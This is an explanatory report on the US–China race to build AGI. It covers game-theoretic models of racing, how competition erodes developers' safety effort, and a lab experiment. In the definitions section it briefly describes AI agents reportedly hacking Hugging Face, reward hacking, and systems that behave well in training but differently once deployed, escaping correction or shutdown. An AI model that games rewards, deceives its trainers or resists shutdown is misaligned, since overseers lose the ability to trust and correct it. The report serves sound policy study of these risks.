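# Governing AGI development during a race between states: international cooperation and state capacity

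## AGI, who is building it, and what makes the effort a race

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Several companies in the United States and China are trying to build it, and many people involved, especially in Washington, describe the effort as a race their country has to win. Whether companies and governments can manage that race depends a good deal on what kind of race it is, and people often mean different things by the word.

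### The basic terms

Definitions of AGI vary in their details. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the US research organisation RAND, define it in terms of tasks that matter to the economy or the military. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require it to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, would include robotics. Without an agreed definition, nobody can be sure when the race is over. Rendall and colleagues note that a few researchers think AGI is already here.

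Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Since September 2026 the US government has also used "super intelligence" as its name for all AI, so an American official who praises it may be referring to something as ordinary as office software. Researchers still use the word in its older sense.

Compute means the specialised chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run AI models. A large share of the most advanced chips comes from Taiwan, whose status is a source of tension between China and the United States. Frontier developers are the companies and institutes that build the most capable models of their time, and they need a great deal of compute to keep doing so.

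Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described how this could work at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Developers would build models that are good at coding and AI research, use them to make the next generation sooner, and repeat. Some of his engineers had already stopped writing code themselves. He also said that AI cannot as easily speed up other steps, such as making chips and training a model. The idea matters to a race because, if AI systems do come to carry out this cycle themselves, a small lead could grow into a large one. Staff at rival AI companies singled out recursive self-improvement in a joint statement in July 2026, and Fortune (2026) reported their concern about systems that design their own successors faster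 than anyone can understand or control.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals that people meant to give it. It can fail because trainers reward a system for results that only approximate what they want, and a capable system finds unintended ways to earn the reward. As an example, Rendall and colleagues cite the agents from the US developer OpenAI that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in the summer of 2026. Alignment can also fail less visibly, when a system behaves well in training for reasons its trainers cannot see, then behaves differently once deployed. Researchers call it "loss of control" when people can no longer correct such a system or switch it off.

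### Who is building it

The main American frontier developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI before co-founding its rival Anthropic, and Musk helped found OpenAI, fell out with its leaders and later started xAI. Google and Meta can pay for AI out of their other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on investors and customers. At Davos, Amodei said that more compute makes a model more capable and that a more capable model earns more. He put Anthropic's revenue at $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. Sales of current models help fund the next step towards AGI, so the race is hard to separate from ordinary business.

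The developers in China include Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, and Huawei makes chips that compete with those of the American company Nvidia. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, 2026).

The US government mostly encourages the country's AI developers. The White House's AI action plan of July 2025 stressed national leadership, and President Trump has declared "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. Successive administrations have also tried to hold China back with export controls, which are legal limits on selling AI chips and chip-making equipment abroad. AI companies sometimes disagree with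 the government about these limits. At Davos, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attacked the administration's willingness to sell chips to China and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

The Chinese government also has ways to influence AI development. The Cyberspace Administration of China keeps a public register of generative AI tools, and the government can decide which foreign chips Chinese companies may import. In January 2026, suppliers to Nvidia had reportedly stopped making parts for one of its chips while they waited to learn whether China would allow it to be imported, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help*. Whether the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI first is disputed.

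### What makes it a race

A race is a contest in which each side values being first or ahead, and speeds up because it expects the other to. Two airlines, by contrast, can compete for passengers for decades without racing, because the one that buys a new aircraft second still flies it at a profit.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, consider an actor to be racing if its decisions about frontier AI come mainly from the goal of speeding up its own development to get AGI before others do. Its priorities are then to reject any rule that slows it down and to slow its competitors if it can, unless something more important outweighs them. By this definition, a government is racing if it rejects a safety rule because a rival might use the delay to reach AGI first, while a company that hurries out a chatbot to win customers is competing but may not be racing to AGI.

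The racing attitude comes from a belief about what the winner would gain. If AGI would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead big enough to overpower every rival, then coming second is worth very little. If latecomers can catch up, being first gives an advantage for a few years. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor of *The Economist*, put these alternatives to Hassabis at Davos. He was sure that AI would not be a "normal technology", but said it was unknown whether the self-improvement loop would fully close.

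The race to build AGI differs from an arms race, in which states compete over weapons and may go on responding to each other's purchases indefinitely. AGI would be used for office work as well as war, companies are among those trying to build it, and much of the urgency comes from the idea that the contest will end once someone succeeds.

A security dilemma can start an arms race even between states that want only to be safe. One state takes steps to protect itself, its rival cannot tell them from preparations for attack, and the rival responds in kind. Abraham and colleagues, who take the idea from the political scientist Robert Jervis, note that this happens especially when offensive and defensive capabilities look alike. AI makes the problem worse, partly because AI capability is harder to count than planes and missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe,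 two of the contributors to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, add that civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. If one country builds a data centre for its hospitals, its rival may see a bid for AGI.

### Three games

Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Suppose two states, A and B, each decide whether to hold back or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below rank the results for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's first in each cell.

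In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is best whatever the other side does.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. B faces the same choice, so both race and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. A promise to hold back does not help, because each side gains by breaking it.

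The stag hunt takes its name from two hunters who can bring down a stag together, while either can catch a rabbit alone.

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best to hold back if B holds back, and to race if B races. The outcome where both hold back and the one where both race are each stable, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. Both sides prefer that both hold back, but doubt about each other can keep them from doing so.

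In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face.

| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

The worst outcome for each side is now the one where both race. If A is certain that B will race, A should back down and settle for second place. Each side therefore has a reason to look as if it will never back down, and loudly vowing to win at any cost can be rational as long as the other side doesn't do the same.

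### Which game describes AGI

A state that believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma should not trust an agreement without penalties or rewards big enough to change what each side gains by cheating. In a stag hunt, evidence that the rival is holding back can be enough, because neither side wants to cheat if the other is keeping the agreement. Much of the disagreement over whether a treaty is possible is about what payoffs the states face.

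The answer turns largely on how dangerous the players think winning would be. An August 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, sets this out with a simple model. Let W be the value of winning the race with a superintelligence that stays under control, and suppose that losing to such a rival is as bad as winning is good. Let p be the chance that the winner loses control, and D the cost of that disaster, which falls on both sides. If neither side builds, both get zero. If A races while B holds back, A can expect

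(1 − p)W − pD.

That payoff is positive only when p, the risk of disaster, is less than W/(W + D), where W is the value of victory and D is the harm from disaster. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below this threshold and a stag hunt above it. For someone who thinks disaster would be nine times as bad as victory would be good, the threshold is a 10 per cent risk.

The threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose, which counts against the familiar argument that nobody could agree to stop because defeat would be unbearable. But the fear of defeat still matters, because the worse defeat would be, the more a state needs to trust its rival to hold back. When p is 20 per cent and D is nine times W, a state should hold back if it puts the chance that its rival is also holding back above about 44 per cent. If defeat is five times as bad as victory is good, that figure rises to about 71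 per cent.

Abraham and colleagues find a similar division in a different model. Two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from accelerating against a cautious rival exceeds the shared risk, and in a stag hunt, a type of coordination game, if the risk is greater. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue firmly that the race is a stag hunt. They contend that racing to superintelligence makes sense only if the winner gains a decisive military advantage, but that the risks of war and of losing control are also highest in that case. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, instead assumes a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and derives mutual sabotage as the outcome. The mathematics cannot show which analysis is right, because each result depends on the assumed payoffs, which are guesses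 about a technology that nobody has built.

The game of Chicken gets less attention. It would fit if two states racing made disaster much more likely than one state racing alone, so that a state facing a determined racer would do better to stay out. Abraham and colleagues assume that the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and they acknowledge that dropping this assumption would change the game.

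### What Hassabis and Amodei said at Davos

In a Bloomberg interview at Davos in January 2026, Emily Chang asked Hassabis, one of the people in the race, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies in the world were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), which reproduces the exchange from Robert Wright's newsletter. He added that a pause would be no use unless the whole world agreed, at least on minimum standards.

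In a separate session with Amodei, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be good. Amodei, who expects AGI sooner than Hassabis does, said he preferred Hassabis's timeline but that they could not slow down to it because geopolitical adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace, and an enforceable agreement with them would be very hard to get. He said that if China were no longer sold the chips, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

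The session's best-known line, "I would prefer that. I think that would be better for the world", was a reply to Minton Beddoes's closing remark that everyone should hope for more time. Transformer attributes the line to Amodei, while the Forum's machine-generated transcript attributes it to Hassabis. The discrepancy matters little because both had already said they would welcome a slower pace.

In *Racing to Ruin*, an economic model of two rival firms, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) interpret the remarks as a stag-hunt preference, meaning that each firm would like to slow down, but only if its rivals do. Transformer described the same situation as a prisoner's dilemma. The remarks allow both readings, because players in a prisoner's dilemma also prefer joint restraint to joint racing. In a stag hunt, however, a company that knew its rival had stopped would stop too, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma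 it would use the opening to pull ahead. Amodei's confidence that he and Hassabis could work things out suggests a stag hunt. It is still only talk, and Wright observed that supporting a universal pause is easy when nobody expects one soon. Hassabis has since become more specific. Semafor reported in July 2026 that he wanted a US standards body to see new models 30 days before launch, with the option of a coordinated slowdown among frontier developers if major risks came to light.

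### Companies and states are different players

In his answer at Davos, Amodei described two contests, one that he thought he could settle with Hassabis and one with China that he thought he could not. Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, saw both kinds in exercises where players acted as companies and governments. Some races were strictly between companies, some between state-backed companies, and some directly between states.

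Companies and states want different things. A company needs revenue and investors, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a firm that stops development keeps earning from the technology it already has. States, as Roussel and colleagues describe them, care mainly about survival, prosperity and their position among other states. Katzke and Futerman give an example of where this can lead. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent risk of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. Suppose it also considers Chinese dominance no better than losing control. A government that thinks only of its own survival will build superintelligence, despite the 10 per cent chance of catastrophe for everybody.

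The race between companies and the race between states also differ in who can enforce an agreement. Google and Anthropic answer to the same government, which could order both to slow down at once so that neither lost ground to the other. No authority can do the same for the United States and China. Models of the race often merge the two levels. Abraham and colleagues, for example, assume that countries guide what their companies do. This keeps the mathematics manageable but leaves out companies' efforts to influence their governments. Big technology and AI companies spent $109 million on lobbying in the US in 2025, by Transformer's count. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta competes with Chinese developers, has called for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". Those are the two priorities in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's account of racing, and a government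 that adopted them would also help Meta's business.

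## How competition lowers the safety effort a developer chooses

Safety effort is the time, money and computing power that a developer spends on making a system safe, and the speed it gives up to do so. Even a developer with no rivals would make some effort, because a system that goes badly wrong can ruin its maker along with everybody else. A race gives the developer a reason to do less. *Against racing to AGI* includes a willingness to sacrifice some safety for competitive advantage in what it means by racing. Economists and political scientists have built several models of how much safety a developer will sacrifice, and these models differ on some important points, including whether extra competitors make things worse.

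### A model in which safety costs speed

Much of this work builds on or disputes *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an Oxford technical report that became a journal article in 2016. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to μ. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety), and its score is c − s, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

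A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. The team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. This is plausible because a team may know its budget and staff without knowing how hard the problem is. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team lower its safety by a small amount ε.

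Its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to the team, and letting an equally safe rival win is worth s(1 − e), so the difference is se and the team gains ε × se/μ. The cost comes from the cases where it would have won anyway. There are 1/n of those, and in each of them its AI is now more dangerous by ε, so the team loses ε/n. It keeps cutting for as long as se/μ is bigger than 1/n, and stops where they are equal:

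s = μ/(ne)

In the paper's formula, the team chooses s = 1 if μ/(ne) exceeds 1, because s = 1 is total safety and s can go no higher.

With μ = 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose full safety (s = 1), and there is no risk of disaster. Two teams with an enmity of 1 choose s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams and the same enmity, s falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. The lower safety leaves every team worse off. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each has an expected payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both took every precaution. The situation is much like the prisoner's dilemma, except that the players choose how much to defect.

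μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. Teams' capabilities range from 0 to μ, and dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If μ is 10, a weak team can rarely catch up by being reckless, and few will try. If μ is close to 0, recklessness decides who wins, and the only equilibrium has no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about μ, which depends on the technology, but can lower the enmity between teams, e, by building trust and the number of teams, n, by merging projects. *Should there be just one western AGI project* warns that merging, though it would reduce racing among Western developers, might lead China to speed up.

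The teams in this model choose once and never see each other's choices. Rivals who can watch each other and respond have more ways to hold back, as in the model by Fudenberg and Koh.

### What rivals know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* shows that, surprisingly, a race can be more dangerous when the teams know more. If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', the weaker teams cut safety more to compensate. If all the teams happen to be weak, the winner will be one that has cut safety heavily.

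If everyone's capability is public, the level of safety the leader chooses depends on the capability gap, Δ, between the top two teams. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up has to lower its own safety to s − Δ, which is also what winning would be worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), so the runner-up leaves the leader alone as long as s is no higher than Δ/e. A leader that is far ahead can therefore be careful, but if the two teams are level, the winner takes no precautions.

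The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| **e = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| **e = 1, μ = 1** | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| **e = 1, μ = 2** | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Ignorance is safest in every row. Whether publicity is worse than private knowledge depends on the enmity and on how much capability matters.

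Whether public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge also depends on luck, which Armstrong and colleagues leave out: in their model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, apply the idea to two states and add a number m for how decisive a lead is. When m is 0, each state has an even chance of winning. When m is 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a state about a 65 per cent chance, and when m is enormous the leader is certain to win, as in the original model. They find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is high, above 6 in the case they plot. With public knowledge, some rivals learn that they are far apart and compete less hard. Others learn that they are close, but they gain little by cutting corners if luck plays a large part.

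The main historical example is the missile race of the late 1950s. The US Air Force thought that the Soviet Union had hundreds of intercontinental missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this belief with boasts that he later admitted were bluff. The United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40, and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. While a false belief drove the missile race, accurate information drove the satellite race. The launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in October 1957 made public that the two countries were close, and President Eisenhower gave priority to an American satellite programme that he had been in no hurry to advance. These cases illustrate the mechanism but hardly test it, because building missiles quickly isn't the same as building them unsafely.

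If AGI development follows the same course as the atomic bomb, the temptation to cut corners will be strongest near the end, once developers are confident about the remaining steps. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and nobody could tell what additional effort would achieve. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for American officials to forecast when they would have a bomb. Funding rose sharply, and the project went ahead with its first test even though the physicist Edward Teller had worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

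A state that is well behind may not race at all. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In this model, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, holds off unless it catches up with the leader.

### Whether more competitors make it worse

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if it arrives. This agrees with the formula μ/(ne), in which doubling the number of teams halves the safety level.

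Working alone a year earlier, Polborn had found nearly the opposite in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). Two rivals were the worst case, and adding more made everybody more careful. The results differ because the models make different assumptions about who can cause a disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, only the winner's AI can, so a team in a crowded race can cut corners knowing that its recklessness probably won't matter, because it probably won't win. In Polborn's model, the least restrained player can cause the catastrophe whether it wins or not. Adding rivals therefore doesn't reduce the danger that player creates, but it does make a little extra recklessness less likely to change who wins. By his formula, two rivals are worse than three only if the players value the prize less than they fear the catastrophe.

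*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds that if every additional lab brings its own danger, each lab may slow down a little as the number of labs grows, but the total danger still rises in the cases he calculates. The assumption that each lab adds its own danger seems the most natural one for AGI. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face although nobody had won the race, and a second developer's agents could have done the same.

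Gan also estimates the size of the effect. In his model, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe on the way. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, they would take 69 months and run a risk of about 4 per cent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent as inputs from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and adjusted his model until racing labs chose that pace. His contribution is to separate the labs' wish to win from a second motive for speed, which is that each lab bears only part of the danger its own speed creates. On average, the wish to win accounts for 65 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, or 44 per cent if the danger at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75.

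### Racing at a loss

In all the models so far, racing could still be a reasonable gamble, with a prize big enough to justify the danger. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical market size, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. In an account of the paper published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she works, Dziuda explained that a firm that stays out still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

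The critical market size also matters for policies that limit compute. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe reverses when the number of firms passes the critical size. Below that size, extra resources can make the outcome safer because each firm can spend more on safety as well as speed.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a similar conclusion about two states that must decide when to deploy AGI, and calls the result a "suicide region". Suppose that AGI is worth 30 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other side. Deploying it costs 10. It is safe with probability 0.8, and if it isn't safe each side loses 200. A state that deploys can expect

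0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = −26.

If the developer waits and its rival deploys the same kind of system, its expected payoff is −0.2 × 200 = −40. Deploying is still the better choice, even though it is a very bad gamble.

With these numbers, a state would rather deploy than let its rival do so whenever AGI is worth more than 12.5, but deploying is worthwhile in itself only above 62.5. The suicide region is the range between these two values. Making the disaster twice as bad raises the upper limit to 112.5 but leaves the lower one unchanged, because both states suffer the loss whichever one deploys, so it cancels out of the comparison. Tan concludes that the size of a shared catastrophe does not deter anyone from racing.

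That conclusion depends on Tan's assumption that if a state waits, its rival will deploy just as early and just as dangerously. If there is instead some chance that the rival would hold back for good, leaving nobody better or worse off, waiting can be as good as deploying. In the example above, this takes a 35 per cent chance, or 17.5 per cent if the disaster is twice as bad. The size of the catastrophe matters again, and a larger one favours restraint. Abraham and colleagues find that a large enough danger makes mutual restraint stable. Tan attributes the difference from his own result to timing, because they consider states that have yet to start racing, while his are already racing and take the rival's acceleration for granted. The suicide region therefore describes what happens once states no longer trust each other to hold back.

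A state has more reason to rush if it believes it is more careful than its rival. If it thinks its own AGI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70, waiting looks like a loss of 60 instead of 40. It should then deploy even if AGI were worth nothing, just to stop its rival from deploying. Tan calls this extra motive a "saviour premium". It grows with the size of the disaster, so the people most afraid of AGI can have the strongest reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in several company leaders. Dario Amodei, for instance, has argued that Anthropic needs to be at the frontier to influence the industry's safety standards.

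### Short races and long ones

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that players are perfectly rational and uses evolutionary game theory, in which developers in a population try out strategies and tend to imitate the most successful ones. A race has multiple rounds, with a small reward in each and a large prize for finishing first. A safe developer incurs a cost every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer avoids this cost and moves at a higher speed, v, but a disaster may wipe out its winnings. A third type of developer starts out safe and then copies whatever its rival did in the previous round.

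When the race is short, the final prize outweighs everything else. Two unsafe developers reach it v times as fast as two safe ones, so developers as a group do better by being safe if the risk of disaster is above 1 − 1/v. But safe conduct spreads by imitation only if the risk is above 1 − 1/(3v). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When the risk is between the two thresholds, the population ends up unsafe even though everyone would be better off if all were safe.

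In a long race, where the reward from each round matters more than the distant prize, safe developers and those who copy their rivals generally come to dominate. Han and colleagues also find cases where low-risk development is too cautious and regulators should encourage risk-taking. That advice, like the 33 per cent threshold, suits a technology whose failures hurt mainly its developers. Han and colleagues report that the results hold if the developers share the damage, but they count only the developers' welfare, and an AGI disaster would harm other people too.

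*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates the same race on networks where a few developers compete with many others and most compete with only a few. Unsafe conduct became much rarer in both short and long races. The result is encouraging, but it comes from populations of at least a hundred developers, and only a handful of companies are anywhere near AGI.

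### How rivalry between states reaches a company

Judging by Amodei's remark about Hassabis at Davos, enmity between companies may be quite low. Enmity between the United States and China is higher, and it can affect a company's safety effort even if the company has no quarrel with anyone in China.

Competition can lower safety effort by weakening regulation. A government that can bind only its own country's developers is in the position of a team in the Armstrong model, because each precaution it demands at home makes a foreign victory more likely. If it considers that victory as bad as a disaster, it will relax rules that it would otherwise want. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses that term for all AI, may be a mild example. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026. The accord hardly loosens the rules, since it commits them to safety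 controls and audits, but it is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan argues that it will not slow the race, since each lab still gains as much from going faster. In his model, even if every lab had to devote a quarter of its compute to safety, five times the assumed share, the risk would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent. This does not prove that the accord leaves speed alone because of fear of China, since companies' dislike of limits would be enough to explain it.

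Companies and their allies can also cite foreign rivals to argue against regulation. Tan gives the example of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays on the race with China were widely read in Washington. Tan says Aschenbrenner treats rigorous safety testing as a burden on progress that the United States cannot accept. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has presented AGI under American leadership as the only protection against an authoritarian version. These arguments may be sincere, but they also suit companies that want fewer rules. Yet competition can lead companies to favor regulation too. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that a firm may want regulation out of self-interest, because a rule that binds its rivals lets it be careful without falling behind. A foreign rival weakens this motive because American law does not bind Chinese developers.

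Secrecy is the third channel. Physicists in several countries published their work on nuclear fission until around 1940. Then, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, American scientists began to conceal their results as a bomb came to seem possible. If AI developers conceal theirs, each has to discover for itself how its systems fail and can repeat mistakes that others have already learned to avoid. Safety findings are hard to share separately from other research because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually also makes it more useful, so a government worried about China may not want it published.

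Gan's model suggests that secrecy could make labs move faster than they would if they chose a pace together. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, each would bear the full danger of its own research, and they would slow to that shared pace. He notes that real publication is late and incomplete, and that foreign rivals can read it.

This is consistent with the finding that ignorance is safest, because that finding concerns knowledge of rivals' progress. It can be dangerous for a company to know that its rival is one month behind, but it is useful for both to know how to stop a model from deceiving its users. If states keep their work secret, spies and product launches may well still reveal who is ahead, while safety research goes unshared. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can get in the way of the trust that an agreement would need.

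### Whether reliable systems sell better

All these models assume that safety work slows developers down. One objection is that customers want AI that works, so a company whose AI deletes their files or invents legal precedents will lose them to a more careful competitor. Safety effort would then help a company win. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) develop this argument further in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They expect that as AI makes work cheap to produce, the scarce resource will be verification, meaning checking that the work is what people wanted. Companies that can vouch for their systems' results would then have an advantage that is hard to copy.

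The Armstrong model can accommodate this. Suppose that, because customers reward reliability, precautions speed a team up until its safety reaches a certain level, and slow it down only beyond that. No team will then go below that level, however fierce the race. If that level is 0.6, five teams with full enmity choose 0.6 instead of 0.2, and the chance of disaster falls from 80 to 40 per cent. Competition still removes any safety effort beyond what customers pay for, so the remaining risk depends largely on how much safety they pay for.

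Customers can only pay for what they can notice. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first popular AI products had output people could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. A system that works alone for days on something complicated is much harder to check. They expect companies to deploy such systems unchecked, because the company keeps the gains while others share the risk. A second AI used to check the first may have the same blind spots. The most worrying kind of failure, a system that behaves well until it has an opportunity to misbehave, would look to a customer like excellent reliability.

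Customers may also be satisfied with a product that harms other people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of recommendation algorithms and addictive content, which spread in a healthy competitive market despite harming individuals and society.

Customers have limited power in a short race, even if they notice everything. Han and colleagues include a chance that an unsafe developer is found out and loses that round's reward, which Cimpeanu and colleagues interpret as customers refusing to adopt its product. With the numbers Han and colleagues use for a race of 100 rounds, an unsafe developer competing with a safe one earns 2.4 per round from the market, while the final prize, averaged over the rounds it needs to win, is worth 150 per round. Unsafe developers dominate at moderate levels of risk even if they are found out half the time. In a race of a million rounds, the prize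 is worth only 0.015 per round, so a developer that is found out loses nearly everything. Customers' demand for reliability is therefore a good reason to expect careful behaviour from a company that plans to sell AI for decades, but a much weaker one if the company believes that AGI is close and that whoever gets there first will not need customers.

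## Evidence on whether competition has lowered safety effort

In formal models, developers with rivals often take fewer precautions than they would alone. Nobody can test this prediction directly by observing the same companies with and without rivals. OpenAI's safety practices have changed as its competitors multiplied, but over the same years its models became far more capable, its revenue grew and its staff learned more about which dangers to expect, any of which could change how much testing a company does. Safety effort is also hard to measure because outsiders see mostly what companies choose to publish.

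The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from experiments that put volunteers in an artificial race, and from what companies and governments have done and the reasons they gave.

### An experiment with an artificial race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. The experiment resembles the evolutionary model of short and long races that Han had earlier helped to build.

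Participants played in pairs, each as a company. In every round, both players simultaneously chose to develop safely or unsafely. A safe choice moved a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe choices also earned more immediately. Two safe players earned 1 unit each and two unsafe players earned 2 each, while an unsafe player facing a safe one earned 2.4 and the safe player earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

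Only winners, including those who tied, risked a setback that would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the group's maximum risk (10, 60 or 90 per cent) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen the unsafe option. A winner in the 60 per cent group who had chosen it in a third of the rounds therefore had a 20 per cent chance of losing those earnings.

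| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices | Expected earnings if both are always unsafe | Expected earnings if both are always safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% | 61 | 59 |
| 60% | 105 | 56% | 27 | 59 |
| 90% | 136 | 56% | 7 | 59 |

Under the rules of the game, over nine rounds, two reckless players in the 10 per cent group would earn slightly more on average than two careful ones. In the 90 per cent group, recklessness would cost both players nearly all their expected earnings, but people still chose it more than half the time.

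Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions: that people would act more safely when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that their appetite for risk, measured with a separate gambling task, would predict their choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10 per cent group after the first results surprised them. That group made more unsafe choices, but the difference is statistically significant only in a simple comparison, not in the main regressions, which allow for differences among the participants.

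The rules may explain why the maximum mattered so little. One unsafe round in nine is enough to beat a rival who always plays safe, and even in the 90 per cent group that round carries only a 10 per cent chance of a setback.

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. Among players who had just played safe and were about level in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice nearly doubled if the rival had just played unsafe. The researchers chose this exploratory analysis after seeing the data. The type of analysis they had registered beforehand allows for some pairs being more reckless throughout. With that method, the odds rise by only about a third, and the result is narrowly short of statistical significance.

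The evidence that falling behind leads players to make unsafe choices, the effect in the paper's title, is weaker. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was ahead cut their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just been unsafe, those ahead were if anything slightly more likely to be unsafe again. One difficulty is that players get ahead by making unsafe choices, so the effects of position and past recklessness are hard to separate.

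A bigger limitation for this question is that every participant had a rival. The experiment can show how people respond to a competitor's conduct, but not whether they would have acted more safely without a competitor. A group playing the same game alone would have come closer to testing that. Older experiments on contests give some support to the idea that competition lowers safety effort. Fernández Domingos and Han cite findings that people take more risks when most of the prize goes to the winner or when they are unlikely to win, although the effect varies with the contest's details.

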